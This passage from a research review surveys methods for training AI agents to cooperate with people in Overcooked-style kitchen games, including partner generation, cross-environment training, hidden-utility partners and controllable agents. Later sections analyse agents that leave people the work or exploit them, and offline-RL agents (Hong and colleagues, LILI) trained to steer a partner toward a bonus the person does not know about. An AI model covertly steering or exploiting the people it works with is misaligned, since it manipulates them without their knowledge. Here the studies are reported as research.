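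The researchers also asked which of the eight conventions people had used. They examined 5,000 situations from the games, of which 2,349 clearly belonged to one convention. Half of these matched the first convention, which was plain self-play, and three of the eight were never the best match. Twenty of the 25 people followed the first convention more than any other, but none followed a single convention throughout. Much of the variety in the set therefore seems to have been absent from these people's play. However, all the situations came from games with the CoMeDi agent, whose habits may have pushed people towards some conventions.

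### Generating partners and searching for difficult ones

A fixed set of eight or 96 partners leaves gaps between them. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the researchers fill these gaps with a model that can generate new partners. Their method, GAMMA, uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder reads a recorded game $\tau$ and compresses one player's style into a short list of numbers, $z$. The decoder receives $z$ and the player's past and predicts the player's next action. Training maximises

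$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\Big[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{0..t-1})\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second keeps the values of $z$ close to a standard bell curve, so that a random draw from that curve will usually decode into a plausible player. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in CoMeDi.) For every training game, GAMMA draws a new $z$ and the agent plays with the partner the decoder produces from it.

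The recordings can come from simulated agents or from people. Liang and colleagues report that GAMMA improved on the earlier methods with either source in their tests with human players. When only a few human recordings are available, they encode those games and draw most training partners from the region where the values of $z$ fall.

GAMMA draws its partners at random, so an agent may spend many games with partners it already handles well. Adversarial training concentrates on difficult partners. A second learner, the adversary, chooses the partner and gets more reward the worse the agent does. In a competitive game this produces strong opponents, but in a shared kitchen the adversary's best choice is a partner that makes scoring impossible, so the agent receives no reward whatever it tries and learns nothing.

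Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, limit this in two ways. Their method, GOAT, gives the adversary control over $z$ but not over the decoder, which stays frozen after training on games between MEP agents. The adversary can therefore pick only partners that the model already knows how to imitate. It also earns a reward for the agent's regret, which they define for a partner $\pi_P$ as

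$$J(\pi_P,\pi_P) - J(\pi_P,\pi_A)$$

In a kitchen where both cooks have to work, a partner that never moves scores 0 with a copy of itself and 0 with the agent. Its regret is therefore 0, and the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. A partner that scores 200 with its copy but only 60 with the agent has a regret of 200 − 60 = 140. This partner is worth practising with, because the score of 200 shows that it is possible to play well with it.

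Neither safeguard would be enough alone. Regret has the same form as the bracket in Sarkar and colleagues' formula, so a partner with a handshake could score 200 with its copy and nothing with the agent, for a regret of 200. The frozen model has to exclude such partners, but it can do so only to the extent that no agent in its training data behaved that way. MEP doesn't reward agents for spoiling a game, so sabotage is unlikely but still possible. Chaudhary and colleagues also tried the frozen model without regret, training the adversary to minimise the score. The adversary kept returning to a small region of useless partners, including one that stood still in a corner, and the resulting agent did worse.

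A study with 40 people compared GOAT with GAMMA, the best earlier method, in Counter Circuit and in Multi-Strategy Counter, a harder kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. In the harder kitchen, teams with GOAT scored 38% more than teams with GAMMA. In Counter Circuit their scores did not differ significantly, perhaps because both were close to the highest possible score.

### Different strategies or unfamiliar states?

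All of these methods assume that agents fail with strangers because strangers follow different strategies. Gessler and colleagues found evidence against this in *OvercookedV2*, where starting self-play games from states that other pairs had reached was enough to close much of the cross-play gap. If the old kitchens mainly test whether an agent has seen enough odd situations, a high score there is weak evidence that the agent can work out a partner's convention.

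This suggests another reading of some earlier results. In Strouse and colleagues' comparison, the greatest gain came from adding untrained and half-trained partners. These partners represent weak players, as the researchers intended, but they also leave dishes in strange places and stand in doorways, so the agent practises in states that two experts would never reach. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of practising with weak players from the benefit of practising in more varied states.

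CoMeDi has the same problem. Mixed-play makes a pair continue from a state produced by mixing two conventions, which is close to what Gessler and colleagues did on purpose. Sarkar and colleagues credit mixed-play with preventing sabotage, and the results from their game on the line support this. But in Coordination Ring, the CoMeDi agent also delivered 5.36 soups per game when paired with a copy of itself, against 3.06 for the version without mixed-play. It was better at cooking even without a stranger to adapt to, which probably explains some of its lead with people.

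A cleaner test would compare how well people play with a self-play agent trained from varied starting states and with an agent trained with many partners. If people did equally well with both, there would be little reason to build a set of training partners. Neither the FCP study nor the CoMeDi study included such a self-play agent.

Gessler and colleagues' new version of the game also limits what each cook can see, which makes it harder to succeed through broad experience alone. If only one cook can see which soup to make, the other has to work it out from that cook's behaviour, no matter how many kitchen states it met in training.

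### Training in many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, went back to self-play and varied the kitchen instead of the partner. With $m$ for a kitchen, $\mathcal{M}$ for the range of kitchens and $J_m$ for the return in kitchen $m$, their method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\big[J_m(\pi_A,\pi_A)\big]$$

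A program generates each kitchen from the walls of one of the five standard layouts. It removes everything else, then puts an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving area on walls that the cooks can reach. It adds a second set wherever there is space, places the cooks, and rotates half of the kitchens by 90 degrees. The program can produce up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ kitchens. The researchers excluded the five standard kitchens to use them for testing.

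Training in many kitchens might help an agent work with new partners because it makes arbitrary routines less useful. A self-play agent that has only seen one kitchen can learn to walk to the third tile from the left and press "interact". In the next kitchen there may be nothing on that tile, so an agent trained in many kitchens has to find the pot and work out which ingredients are missing. Jha and colleagues compared two self-play agents in Counter Circuit, one that had learned to walk clockwise and one anticlockwise. The two did badly together. Both kept to a narrow route and used at most one pot, and a person walking the other way could easily push them onto tiles where they had almost no experience. A CEC agent used more of the floor, spent most of its time near the pots, piles and serving area, and could work with either self-play agent.

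In simulation, CEC agents from separate training runs worked together better in the five standard kitchens than FCP agents did, even though the FCP agents had trained in those kitchens. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the FCP agents scored zero. Further training in a single kitchen improved the CEC agent's results there but worsened its results in new ones.

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people to play in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CEC scored significantly higher with them than FCP ($p<.001$), but lower than an agent trained by Yan and colleagues' method, which uses a partly random partner and predicts its actions. In the questionnaires, however, people rated CEC the most adaptive and least frustrating partner, and they rated the version with extra training in the test kitchen significantly higher than Yan and colleagues' agent ($p<.01$). CEC agents also collided with people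 least often.

The researchers suggest that the low score and the high ratings have the same cause. The agent gets out of people's way even when this costs time, and it goes along with poor plans. This is pleasant for the person, but it can leave the pair in a bad routine that a more assertive partner would have broken. The training doesn't reward the agent for helping a person find a better routine.

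The paper's appendix reports a test in a simple grid game where two players had to move to opposite goal squares. CEC agents from separate runs earned 0.931 of the maximum, close to the 0.955 of a perfect partner. When the researchers added a second, equally good pair of goals, so that the players also had to agree on a pair, the figure fell to 0.404, still better than FCP's 0.251. If the two CEC figures use the same scale, the fall is much larger than the "slight performance reduction" that the paper describes. Varied environments seem to help less when several solutions are equally good.

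### Many partners in many kitchens

Jha and colleagues tried varying the partner and the kitchen together by adding Yan and colleagues' method to CEC, so that half of the partner's behaviour was random. The average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens dropped from 130.51 to 28.21. Jha and colleagues thought that random partners in constantly changing kitchens made the rewards too noisy to learn from, and that a larger network and longer training might be necessary.

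In 2026, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reported a combination that works, called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). It follows the two stages of FCP but runs both of them across generated kitchens. The researchers first train several agents with the CEC objective and save early, middle and late copies of each. A new agent then trains with the frozen set $\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{M}}$, which consists of six agents and their earlier copies, and maximises

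$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M},\ \pi_P \sim \mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{M}}}\big[J_m(\pi_A,\pi_P)\big] - \lambda L_{\text{pred}}$$

The last term is a penalty for wrong predictions. At each step, the agent's network summarises the game so far in a list of numbers and uses this summary, together with the agent's own next action, to predict the next state of the kitchen. Because the partner moves at the same time, predicting that a third onion will appear in the pot requires the network to represent both the rule that pots hold onions and the likelihood that the partner will drop one in. The policy chooses its actions from the same summary, so it can use whatever the network learns about the partner.

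The researchers found that a simple classifier could identify from the summary alone whether the agent was playing with an early, middle or late copy, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The same test on a CEC agent did not show this improvement. The CECP agent also adapted its play to its partner's skill. In Coordination Ring, for example, when the upper pot holds two onions and the nearer pot holds one, an agent with a well-trained partner usually puts its onion in the nearer pot and leaves the partner to finish. With a weak partner, it tends to turn to the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. When the researchers applied the classifier to games with people, the players it labelled as late-stage reported the most experience with Overcooked, though the labels matched reported experience only loosely.

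In the 73-person study, each participant played one game with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP had the highest average score, ahead of FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, CEC and a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. Participants also rated it highest for adapting to them and lowest for frustration and for getting in the way. CEC had earlier received good ratings but scored lower than its strongest rival, Yan and colleagues' agent. CECP may be the best of all these methods with people, but nobody has shown this yet, because the study did not include Yan and colleagues' agent, GAMMA or GOAT.

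The study also does not show which part of CECP helped people, because CEC and CECP differ in both their partners and the prediction task. Removing the prediction task lowered scores with other agents, but the researchers did not test that version with people. CECP also needs several fully trained agents before its final agent can start to learn.

Their most important finding for the dispute over unfamiliar states comes from a small foraging game in which two players earn a reward only if they go to the same one of two goals. CEC agents did well when the goals moved to new places, as long as they played with a familiar partner. They did worse when only the partner was new, a drop that unfamiliar places cannot explain. When both the partner and the places were new, they earned about half as much as CECP agents. Different CEC agents seem to have settled on different ways of choosing between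 two equally good goals.

CEC agents split in a similar way in the kitchen. When the researchers put them in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring with an onion, some preferred to go up and start a clockwise lap, while others preferred to go right, even though all of them had trained in a huge range of kitchens. Varying the kitchen removes routines that depend on a particular tile, but a rule such as "go clockwise" works in any kitchen with a loop, and self-play gives agents no reason to prefer it to the opposite rule.

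The evidence from the kitchen is weaker than that from the foraging game because it compares action probabilities, and agents can act differently and still be compatible, as Sarkar and colleagues pointed out. By this measure, the CEC agents differed from each other less in Coordination Ring than FCP's partners did (0.245 against 0.384), so training in many kitchens may reduce conventions there without removing them. Gessler and colleagues are probably right that limited experience explains much of the failure in the old kitchens, but an agent with very broad experience still has to find out which way its partner intends to go.

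### Whether human data are needed

In Strouse and colleagues' study, FCP, which used no recordings of people, beat an agent trained with a cloned human. FCP trained with 96 partners, while the other agent trained with one, cloned from half of the data in five recorded games per kitchen. The result shows that many simulated partners are better than one rough copy of people. The study did not test an equally large and varied set of partners built from human play, so it does not settle whether recordings are unnecessary. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

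Liang and colleagues came closer to that comparison by training their generative model on human recordings. Contrary to the earlier result, they found that human data improved performance with real players, especially in the more complex kitchen. GOAT later beat GAMMA in that kitchen without any human recordings, but that study tested only a GAMMA agent trained on simulated partners, not the version trained with human data. An agent can clearly become a good partner without human data, but how much human data would improve it remains an open question.

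One reason to expect human recordings to help is that they can show how likely a real partner is to play a given convention. Sarkar and colleagues had to leave this probability, $p(\pi_n)$, out of their objective, and simulated play cannot reveal it. Liang and colleagues in effect estimate it when they draw partners from the region where human games fall. Without recordings, an agent has to prepare for every convention that training produces, including those that people never use, and then identify the one its partner is using during the game. CECP suggests that agents can do some of this, although the paper notes that the network captures a partner's general skill better than the partner's exact intentions.

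Recordings may matter more when people want something other than the highest score. FCP assumes a fixed and known reward, and Strouse and colleagues warn that it may produce poor partners if this reward does not match how people approach the task. The agent practised only with partners that had learned to deliver soups and with untrained copies that acted at random, so it never met a partner with another aim.

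## When the agent ignores the partner's wishes or leaves it the work

A large set of simulated partners helps little if they all cook the same thing. Yu and colleagues showed this in a kitchen they designed, Distant Tomato, where a soup of three onions or three tomatoes earns 20 points and a mixed soup earns nothing. Tomato soup cooks in 10 time steps instead of 20, but fetching tomatoes takes so many extra moves that making onion soup earns more points overall.

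The researchers trained an agent for this kitchen with Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), using frozen self-play partners. Every partner had settled on onion soup, and so did the agent. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent kept adding onions to the same pot, which made the soup worthless.

### Why the agent spoils the soup

Unlike the bots that later researchers programmed to be selfish, the agent had nothing to gain from this, because it lost the same 20 points as the person.

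The trouble starts with how the partners trained. Each one learned by self-play to maximise the shared score, and because tomato soup wastes time, none of them kept making it. The agent then trained for the best average return with these partners. If a fraction $q$ of them had cooked tomato soup, its objective would have been

$$(1-q)\,J_{\text{onion}}(\pi_A) + q\,J_{\text{tomato}}(\pi_A)$$

where the two terms are its average returns with onion cooks and with tomato cooks. When $q = 0$ the second term disappears, and an agent that would ruin every tomato soup gets the same training score as one that would help. The set probably also contained a few random players that dropped the odd tomato into a pot, since FCP includes untrained copies. But a random player seldom finishes a soup, so the agent had little chance to learn what to do next.

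Adding more partners of the same kind would not have raised $q$. Yu and colleagues increased the set from 36 partners to 72 in three onion-only kitchens, and scores with models cloned from human play barely changed.

A conflict over which soup to make is also harder to settle than a conflict over conventions. Two cooks who meet head-on in Coordination Ring usually don't care which way they go round, so either loses little by giving way. A person who wants tomato soup can give way only by accepting a different soup.

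### Hidden-utility self-play

To get partners with other aims, Yu and colleagues gave each one a private reward function. Their method, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), trains two policies together. The partner $\pi_w$ maximises a hidden reward $R_w$ that only it can see, while its teammate $\pi_a$ maximises the team's score $R_t$. Training looks for an equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing alone:

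$$\pi_w \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi_a, \pi \mid R_w), \qquad \pi_a \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi_w \mid R_t)$$

The researchers proved that any fixed way of playing can be the partner's half of such an equilibrium, given some hidden reward. Starting from the partner's behaviour, they find the teammate's best reply, treat that reply as part of the environment, and construct rewards that make the partner's most frequent actions the most valuable.

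The proof assumes that the partner's actions depend only on the current state of the kitchen, so it doesn't cover a person who gives up on tomatoes after the agent has ruined two soups. The hidden reward also doesn't show what somebody wants, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. For example, a player may cook tomatoes because they prefer them or because they haven't noticed the onions.

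In practice, nobody can search all possible reward functions, so the researchers limited $R_w$ to a weighted count of events:

$$R_w = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s, a_1, a_2)$$

Here $\phi_k$ records whether event $k$ happened, and $w_k$ is how much the partner values it. In Distant Tomato, the weight was 0, 10 or 20 for taking a tomato from the dispenser, −10, 0 or 10 for putting an onion in a pot, and −10 or 0 for delivering a soup. The partner's reward also included either all of the team's points or none of them. A random draw of these weights might produce a partner that collects tomatoes and avoids onions, or one that cooks but prefers not to deliver soups.

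The researchers drew 36 sets of weights and trained a partner for each. Many of these partners behaved alike, so they selected a varied half. If $n_k^{(i)}$ is the average number of times event $k$ happens in a game with partner $i$, the variety of a set $S$ is

$$\sum_{i,j \in S}\ \sum_k c_k\,\big|n_k^{(i)} - n_k^{(j)}\big|$$

where $c_k$ keeps frequent events from dominating. Starting from a random partner, the program repeatedly added the one that raised this total most, until it had 18. Keeping all 36 made the final agent worse. With a cloned human in Counter Circuit, its score fell from about 107 to 84.

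The full training set combined these 18 partners with 18 ordinary ones from Maximum Entropy Population training (MEP), which had learned to maximise the team's score. The final agent then trained with all of them and, like the FCP agent, could draw on a partner's earlier moves. Its objective was

$$\max_{\pi_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}\big[J(\pi_A, \pi_w \mid R_t)\big]$$

The reward in this formula is still $R_t$. The agent learns to help with tomato soup because the soup earns points, and training never rewards it for giving the partner what $R_w$ values. If a person liked arranging dishes on the counters, the agent would learn to score points despite the dishes.

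### How people got on with the new agent

Yu and colleagues first tested the HSP agent with a scripted bot that only put tomatoes in pots. Agents from three earlier population methods scored between 16 and 23 on average with this bot. The HSP agent scored 278, or about 14 soups, and had to plate and deliver them all itself.

The researchers then recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. Each volunteer first played freely with four agents and ranked them by helpfulness, then played 24 games with instructions to score as high as possible. The HSP agent ranked first in four of the kitchens. In Coordination Ring, people ranked the MEP agent higher, even though the researchers describe HSP as the only agent that could make way for another player. The FCP agent, for example, tended to take a plate and wait beside the pot, and would not move aside when somebody needed to pass.

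In Distant Tomato, the HSP agent correctly added tomatoes to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times on average, which the other agents never did. It also made fewer wrong placements, averaging 0.21 compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others.

Its scores in that kitchen were no better than FCP's. It averaged 332 and 306 points in the two starting positions, compared with 351 and 321 for FCP, though scores varied so much between games that the difference means little. On score alone, the agent that spoils tomato soup would look at least as good as the one that helps. People told to score high could switch to onions, which suited every agent. An agent that goes along with tomatoes may also let a pair spend its time on the slower soup.

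The HSP agent did score higher in two other kitchens. In Counter Circuit, it earned about 157 points per game, compared with 136 for MEP, and passed onions over the central table more often. In Many Orders, which has three pots and several recipes, it earned 383 points, while the other agents earned at most 324 and mostly ignored the middle pot.

The tomato result depends partly on hand-tuned rewards. In Distant Tomato, the researchers gave agents extra training rewards for picking up a tomato when a tomato soup needed one and for adding it to the pot, and a penalty of 15 for putting a tomato in an empty pot. These rewards faded only to half strength. FCP partners never made tomato soup, so an FCP agent could rarely earn the extra points, and so training with varied partners was still essential. But the designers had to know in advance that a partner might want tomatoes. The penalty also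 taught the agent to help with tomato soups but never to start one.

### Letting the person set the agent's behaviour

An agent can also learn what a person wants by being told. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained agents with settings that a player could change before each round. Their method, Behavior Shaping, adds personal rewards for three jobs: putting an onion in a pot, plating a soup and delivering it. If $\omega_k$ is the weight on job $k$, the agent's reward becomes

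$$r' = R(s,a) + \sum_k \psi_k(s, a \mid \omega_k)$$

where $\psi_k$ pays the agent $\omega_k$ each time it does that job itself. Training draws new weights at random for every game and shows them to the agent, so a single network learns to behave differently under different settings. Afterwards, a person can choose −1 ("discourage"), 0 ("neutral") or 1 ("encourage").

In this version of the game, each delivery gives both players 1 point. The "delivering dishes" control sets the weights for both plating and delivering. An agent set to "discourage" earns $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ if it plates and delivers a soup, but 1 if the person does both jobs. An agent set to "encourage" earns 3 if it does both jobs and 1 if the person does them. The setting therefore changes who does the work, while both players still have an incentive to get the soup served.

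In the first experiment, 59 people played with the Behavior Shaping agent, with all its weights set to zero, and with an ordinary self-play agent. They weren't shown any settings. They scored significantly higher with the Behavior Shaping agent in four of the five standard kitchens, and usually preferred it in those kitchens too. Practising with copies of itself under random settings seems to have helped the agent in the same way as training with a varied set of partners.

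The exception was Forced Coordination, where one player (here the agent) does all three jobs and the other (the person) only passes supplies. The researchers point out that the settings affect only those three jobs, so changing them in the agent's training did little to vary how its practice partners passed supplies.

The second experiment gave 116 people three versions of the agent: one with settings they could choose, one with fixed settings they could see, and one with hidden settings. After each round, they rated the agent on a 21-step scale. McDonald and Gonzalez adjusted the ratings for score so that an agent would not look better just for delivering more soup.

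At the same score, people rated the agent they controlled 0.83 steps more enjoyable and 0.94 steps more effective than the one with visible fixed settings. They found the two equally predictable. Seeing the settings seems to have made the agent predictable, and choosing them made it more pleasant to work with. When the agent failed to follow the settings, its ratings fell more if the person had chosen them. When people could choose their partner for the last round, most were likely to pick the controllable agent in every kitchen.

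In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Asymmetric Advantages, people tended to encourage the agent to do one job and discourage it from doing the other, although different settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people will give up some points for a predictable partner. But players had only three practice rounds with the controls in each kitchen, so many may not have known which of the nine combinations was best. Others may have wanted a job of their own. Whatever the reason, a person who tells the agent to handle onions and leave the deliveries has chosen to do the deliveries.

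### Who ends up doing the work

Most agents in these studies have no such controls, and training determines how the work is divided. For example, the human-trained agent that Carroll and colleagues built in 2019 learned poorly in one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages and left most of the hard work to the clone.

The shared reward makes such an outcome easy to reach. The agent earns 20 points for every soup, including those the clone makes alone. Early in training the agent is clumsy, and its attempts to help may block the clone and lose the team a delivery, so it earns more by keeping out of the way than by trying to cook. To do better still, it has to find by chance a whole sequence of useful actions that fits what its partner is doing. Biswas and colleagues relate this to a known problem called a shadowed equilibrium, in which agents settle for working separately because they rarely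 try cooperating during training. They add that people may make up for an idle agent, which keeps the team's score high and hides the problem.

The reward has no term for effort, so the agent gains nothing by resting. It does less than it could because it never learned to do more.

In their 2026 CoGrid study, McDonald and Gonzalez paired 23 people with a self-play agent for 20 games each in Cramped Room. Over time, people delivered a growing share of the soups, but scores did not change significantly, whereas pairs of humans improved steadily. The researchers suggest that people would rather deliver soups than fill pots, and that the agent is capable enough to keep the score up while the person learns.

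The study doesn't show that people gradually took on more of the work. Of the nine uses of "interact" that go into a soup, six are for picking up three onions and putting them in the pot, and three are for fetching a dish, filling it and serving. Someone who switches from a mixture of jobs to only delivering soups does a third of these interactions, so their share of the work may well fall while their share of deliveries rises to 100%. The researchers reported who delivered the soups but did not report onion handling, walking or waiting. They present the study as a demonstration of their software.

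An agent can also do too much of the work. In early tests, Yu and colleagues found that people felt uncomfortable when the agent was much faster than they were and left them little to contribute, which suggests that people don't simply want to do as little as possible. For the main study, the researchers slowed the agent by adding seven idle steps before each move.

### Telling exploitation from a fair arrangement

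An unequal division of work may be the best way to score. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the cook nearer the onions should probably fill the pots. Researchers could test whether a division is efficient by making the agent take on more of the person's work. If the team then delivers fewer soups, the original division was efficient. If the score stays the same or rises, the agent was leaving the person work it could have done.

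Efficiency doesn't settle whether the person is better off. Suppose the person's own value for a game is

$$V_H = J - \lambda\,E_H$$

where $J$ is the team's return, $E_H$ is the person's effort and $\lambda$ is how much they mind it. An agent exploits the person when it chooses a policy that raises $J$ but lowers $V_H$, compared with another policy it could have followed. For example, an agent that never steps aside might gain the pair one extra soup, worth 20 points, by making the person walk 30 extra steps. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the person gains 5 on balance, and at $\lambda = 1$ they lose 10. The game's score is the same in both cases.

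By this test, the agent that put onions in tomato soup was not exploiting anyone, because its own return fell too. An idle agent that could have scored more by helping is not exploiting its partner either. The closest case so far is the 2019 agent that kept to the shorter path while carrying its dish and left people to avoid collisions. Nobody measured how much this hindered them or whether they minded.

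The studies record different pieces of what the test would need.

| Study | Who did which jobs | Who gave way | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Described for some kitchens | Described, not counted | Not in the main results |
| Yu and colleagues | Counts of some jobs, such as onion passes | Described from games and comments | Ranking of the agents |
| McDonald and Gonzalez, controllable agents | Settings chosen, not work done | Not reported | Ratings and choice of partner |
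| McDonald and Gonzalez, CoGrid | Deliveries only | Not reported | Not in the main results |

None of the four includes effort or idle time in its main results with people, although Biswas and colleagues list other studies that measured human and robot idle time or counted each cook's productive actions. Yu and colleagues calculated each player's share of the onions placed and soups delivered, but used these shares to show that models trained to imitate people vary less in how they play than people do. Calculating the same shares for each agent would show which agents leave more of this work to people.

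Even a complete record of who did what might not match what people find fair. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) studied a virtual bakery where a simulated robot assigned cookie-decorating jobs to two workers. For each worker, one of its measures multiplies the number of jobs of each type by how good the worker is at that type, then adds up the results. Equal totals count as fair. If each worker is good at one job and bad at the other, the measure counts it as fair even to give both of them the job they are bad at.

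Chang and colleagues found that measures of this kind, based on skill and preference, might not match how fair the arrangement felt to six people who did the work themselves. They designed a measure based on equity and tried it with seven more people, with encouraging results. Both groups were very small, and every participant worked with the efficiency-only robot first, so practice could have affected the comparison. Earlier research had found that skill-based measures agreed with the judgment of people watching as a supervisor would. The people doing the work may judge fairness differently, so a study of exploitation has to ask them how fair the arrangement feels.

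## Learning to steer people from recordings of human play (2023)

The methods described so far train an agent to respond well to whatever its partner does. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023) trained agents to change what the partner does. Their games included a scoring bonus that the person did not know about, such as double points for a soup made only of tomatoes. The two players could not talk, so the agent could earn the bonus only by changing how it worked or getting the person to work differently.

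The agent learned from recordings of pairs of people playing and did not play with anyone until the final tests. This approach, offline reinforcement learning, uses only recorded play to search for the policy that would earn the most reward. Hong and colleagues chose it because practising with people is expensive and, outside a game, can be dangerous. It also needs no simulated person. Part of their design comes from LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), an earlier system for robots that did learn by playing.

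### LILI and its scripted opponents

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) introduced LILI, a method meant to let a robot anticipate how another player would change from one round to the next. In the main experiment, one robot arm shot a puck across an air hockey table and another tried to block it. The shooter aimed left, middle or right, and a fixed rule made it aim away from where the blocker had ended the previous round. The blocker could not see where the shooter was aiming.

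Let $z^i$ be the shooter's strategy in round $i$ and $\tau^i$ the record of what happened in that round. The strategy stays the same during a round and can change afterwards:

$$z^{i+1} \sim f(\cdot \mid z^i, \tau^i)$$

The blocker never observes $z$ or the rule $f$. Like GAMMA, it has an encoder, which here turns the record of the last round into a few numbers that represent the next strategy. A decoder uses these numbers to predict the movements and rewards of the next round, and both networks learn from its errors. The blocker's policy uses the same numbers to choose where to move.

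An agent with only these parts would predict the other player without trying to change it. LILI influences the other player because it maximises reward over all rounds together:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i} \gamma^i\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t, z^i)\Big]$$

Since the record of one round affects the strategy in the next, ending a round in a certain place can help later. Xie and colleagues gave no separate reward for influence, although some later researchers did.

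A simple simulated game shows the effect. The agent had to approach an invisible target on a circle. The target moved one step clockwise if the agent ended a round inside the circle, and one step counterclockwise if it ended outside. An agent that planned for one round at a time followed the target accurately wherever it went. LILI learned to alternate between ending inside and outside the circle, which kept the target moving back and forth near the agent's starting point. LILI didn't get as close to the target as it could have, but it traveled a shorter distance.

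On the air hockey table, a blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of shots. One trained with a standard algorithm and no encoder stopped 44%, and LILI stopped 91% of the last 100 shots. The researchers also gave the blocker extra reward for blocking shots on the left. With LILI as the blocker, the shooter aimed left 41% of the time, whereas it aimed equally often in all three directions when the blocker planned only one round ahead. The shooter's rule never let it aim the same way twice in a row, so it could aim left at most 50% of the time.

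These results don't show that LILI can influence a person. LILI had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which worked against the robot's regular shots but failed when people shot imperfectly. Xie and colleagues therefore tested only the version that plans one round at a time, and with a single human expert who also aimed away from the last block. That version blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 of 40 for the standard algorithm. The pandemic had prevented a planned study with at least ten people.

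People also remember more than one round. When the researchers made the simulated target respond to the agent's last 11 rounds instead of its last one, LILI's average reward fell from −0.72 to −4.49, not much better than the −5.16 average of an agent with no encoder.

### A partner with a plan the agent cannot see

In a kitchen, a partner can change plans in the middle of a game. Hong and colleagues represent this with what they call a hidden Markov decision process. It adds the partner's latent strategy $z$, meaning the partner's current plan, to the usual states and actions. Two rules then describe each time step:

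$$s' \sim P(s' \mid s, a, z), \qquad z' \sim P^z(z' \mid s, a, z)$$

The rule $P$ gives the next state of the kitchen, which depends on the partner's plan $z$ because the partner is moving too. The rule $P^z$ allows that plan to change in response to the agent's action $a$. If the partner is heading for the onions and the agent gets in the way, $z$ may switch from "get an onion" to "get a tomato".

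The agent can influence its partner in two ways. It can change the kitchen, for example by leaving a plate within reach, so that a person with the same habits acts differently. It can also change the person's plan. The clone that Carroll and colleagues used in 2019 could be influenced only through the kitchen, because its choices depended only on the current state. Hong and colleagues studied plate-passing as a case where the person's policy stays fixed, and blocking as a case where the plan changes.

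### How an agent can learn a tactic that nobody recorded

For plate-passing the agent does not have to infer a plan, and ordinary offline reinforcement learning is enough. The agent learns a Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Training adjusts $Q$ until each value matches the reward received at that step plus the discounted value of what comes next:

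$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. The recorded change from $s$ to $s'$ already includes the effect of the partner's move, so the agent needs no separate model of the person.

This formula can combine parts of different games. Suppose a soup earns 40 points if the partner delivers it and 20 if the agent does, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. One recording ends just after a player puts a plate on the counter near the partner. In another, a plate is already on that counter, and the partner uses it to deliver a soup one step later. (Real deliveries take longer.) Training on the second recording gives the state with the plate on the counter a value of $0.9 \times 40 = 36$. Putting the plate there leads to that state, so that action has a value of $0.9 \times 36 = 32.4$. If the agent instead delivers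 the soup itself one step later, the value is $0.9 \times 20 = 18$. The agent will therefore pass the plate, even though no recorded pair did this from start to finish.

The partner may ignore the plate. If the agent then gets no reward, passing is worth $32.4p$, where $p$ is the probability that the partner takes the plate, and it beats delivering alone when $p$ is above $18/32.4 \approx 0.56$. The threshold is lower if the agent can go back for the plate. If it could still deliver the soup itself three steps after putting the plate down, a failed pass would be worth $0.9^3 \times 20 \approx 14.6$, and passing would be better whenever $p$ was above about 0.19.

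A behaviour-cloned agent could not discover this, because it would leave plates near its partner about as rarely as people did, however much reward the action might bring.

Estimates of $p$ from the recordings can be wrong. A player who picks up a plate from the counter may have put it there for their own use, which makes them more likely to take it than someone who finds a plate left by an agent. The agent receives the state of the kitchen as 64 hand-chosen numbers, based on those used in 2019, which include the position of the nearest plate but not who left it there. If 80% of the recorded players took the plate but only 40% of people would take it from the agent, training would value the pass at 25.9 when it was worth 13.0, less than the 18 from delivering alone. The agent cannot discover this mistake without playing with people.

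### Conservative Q-learning

Actions that nobody took in a given situation cause a more general problem. The recordings contain no outcome for them, so the network has to estimate their value. Some estimates will be too high, and a policy that always picks the highest value will favour the actions the network overestimates. An agent that practised in the kitchen would correct these errors by trying the actions, but an offline agent cannot, and the errors spread to earlier states because their values are calculated from later ones. Training with a clone has a similar weakness, since reinforcement learning exploits the clone's errors.

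Hong and colleagues used a method called conservative Q-learning to limit such errors. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had introduced it as a small addition to existing algorithms. At each update it chooses the new $Q$ that minimises

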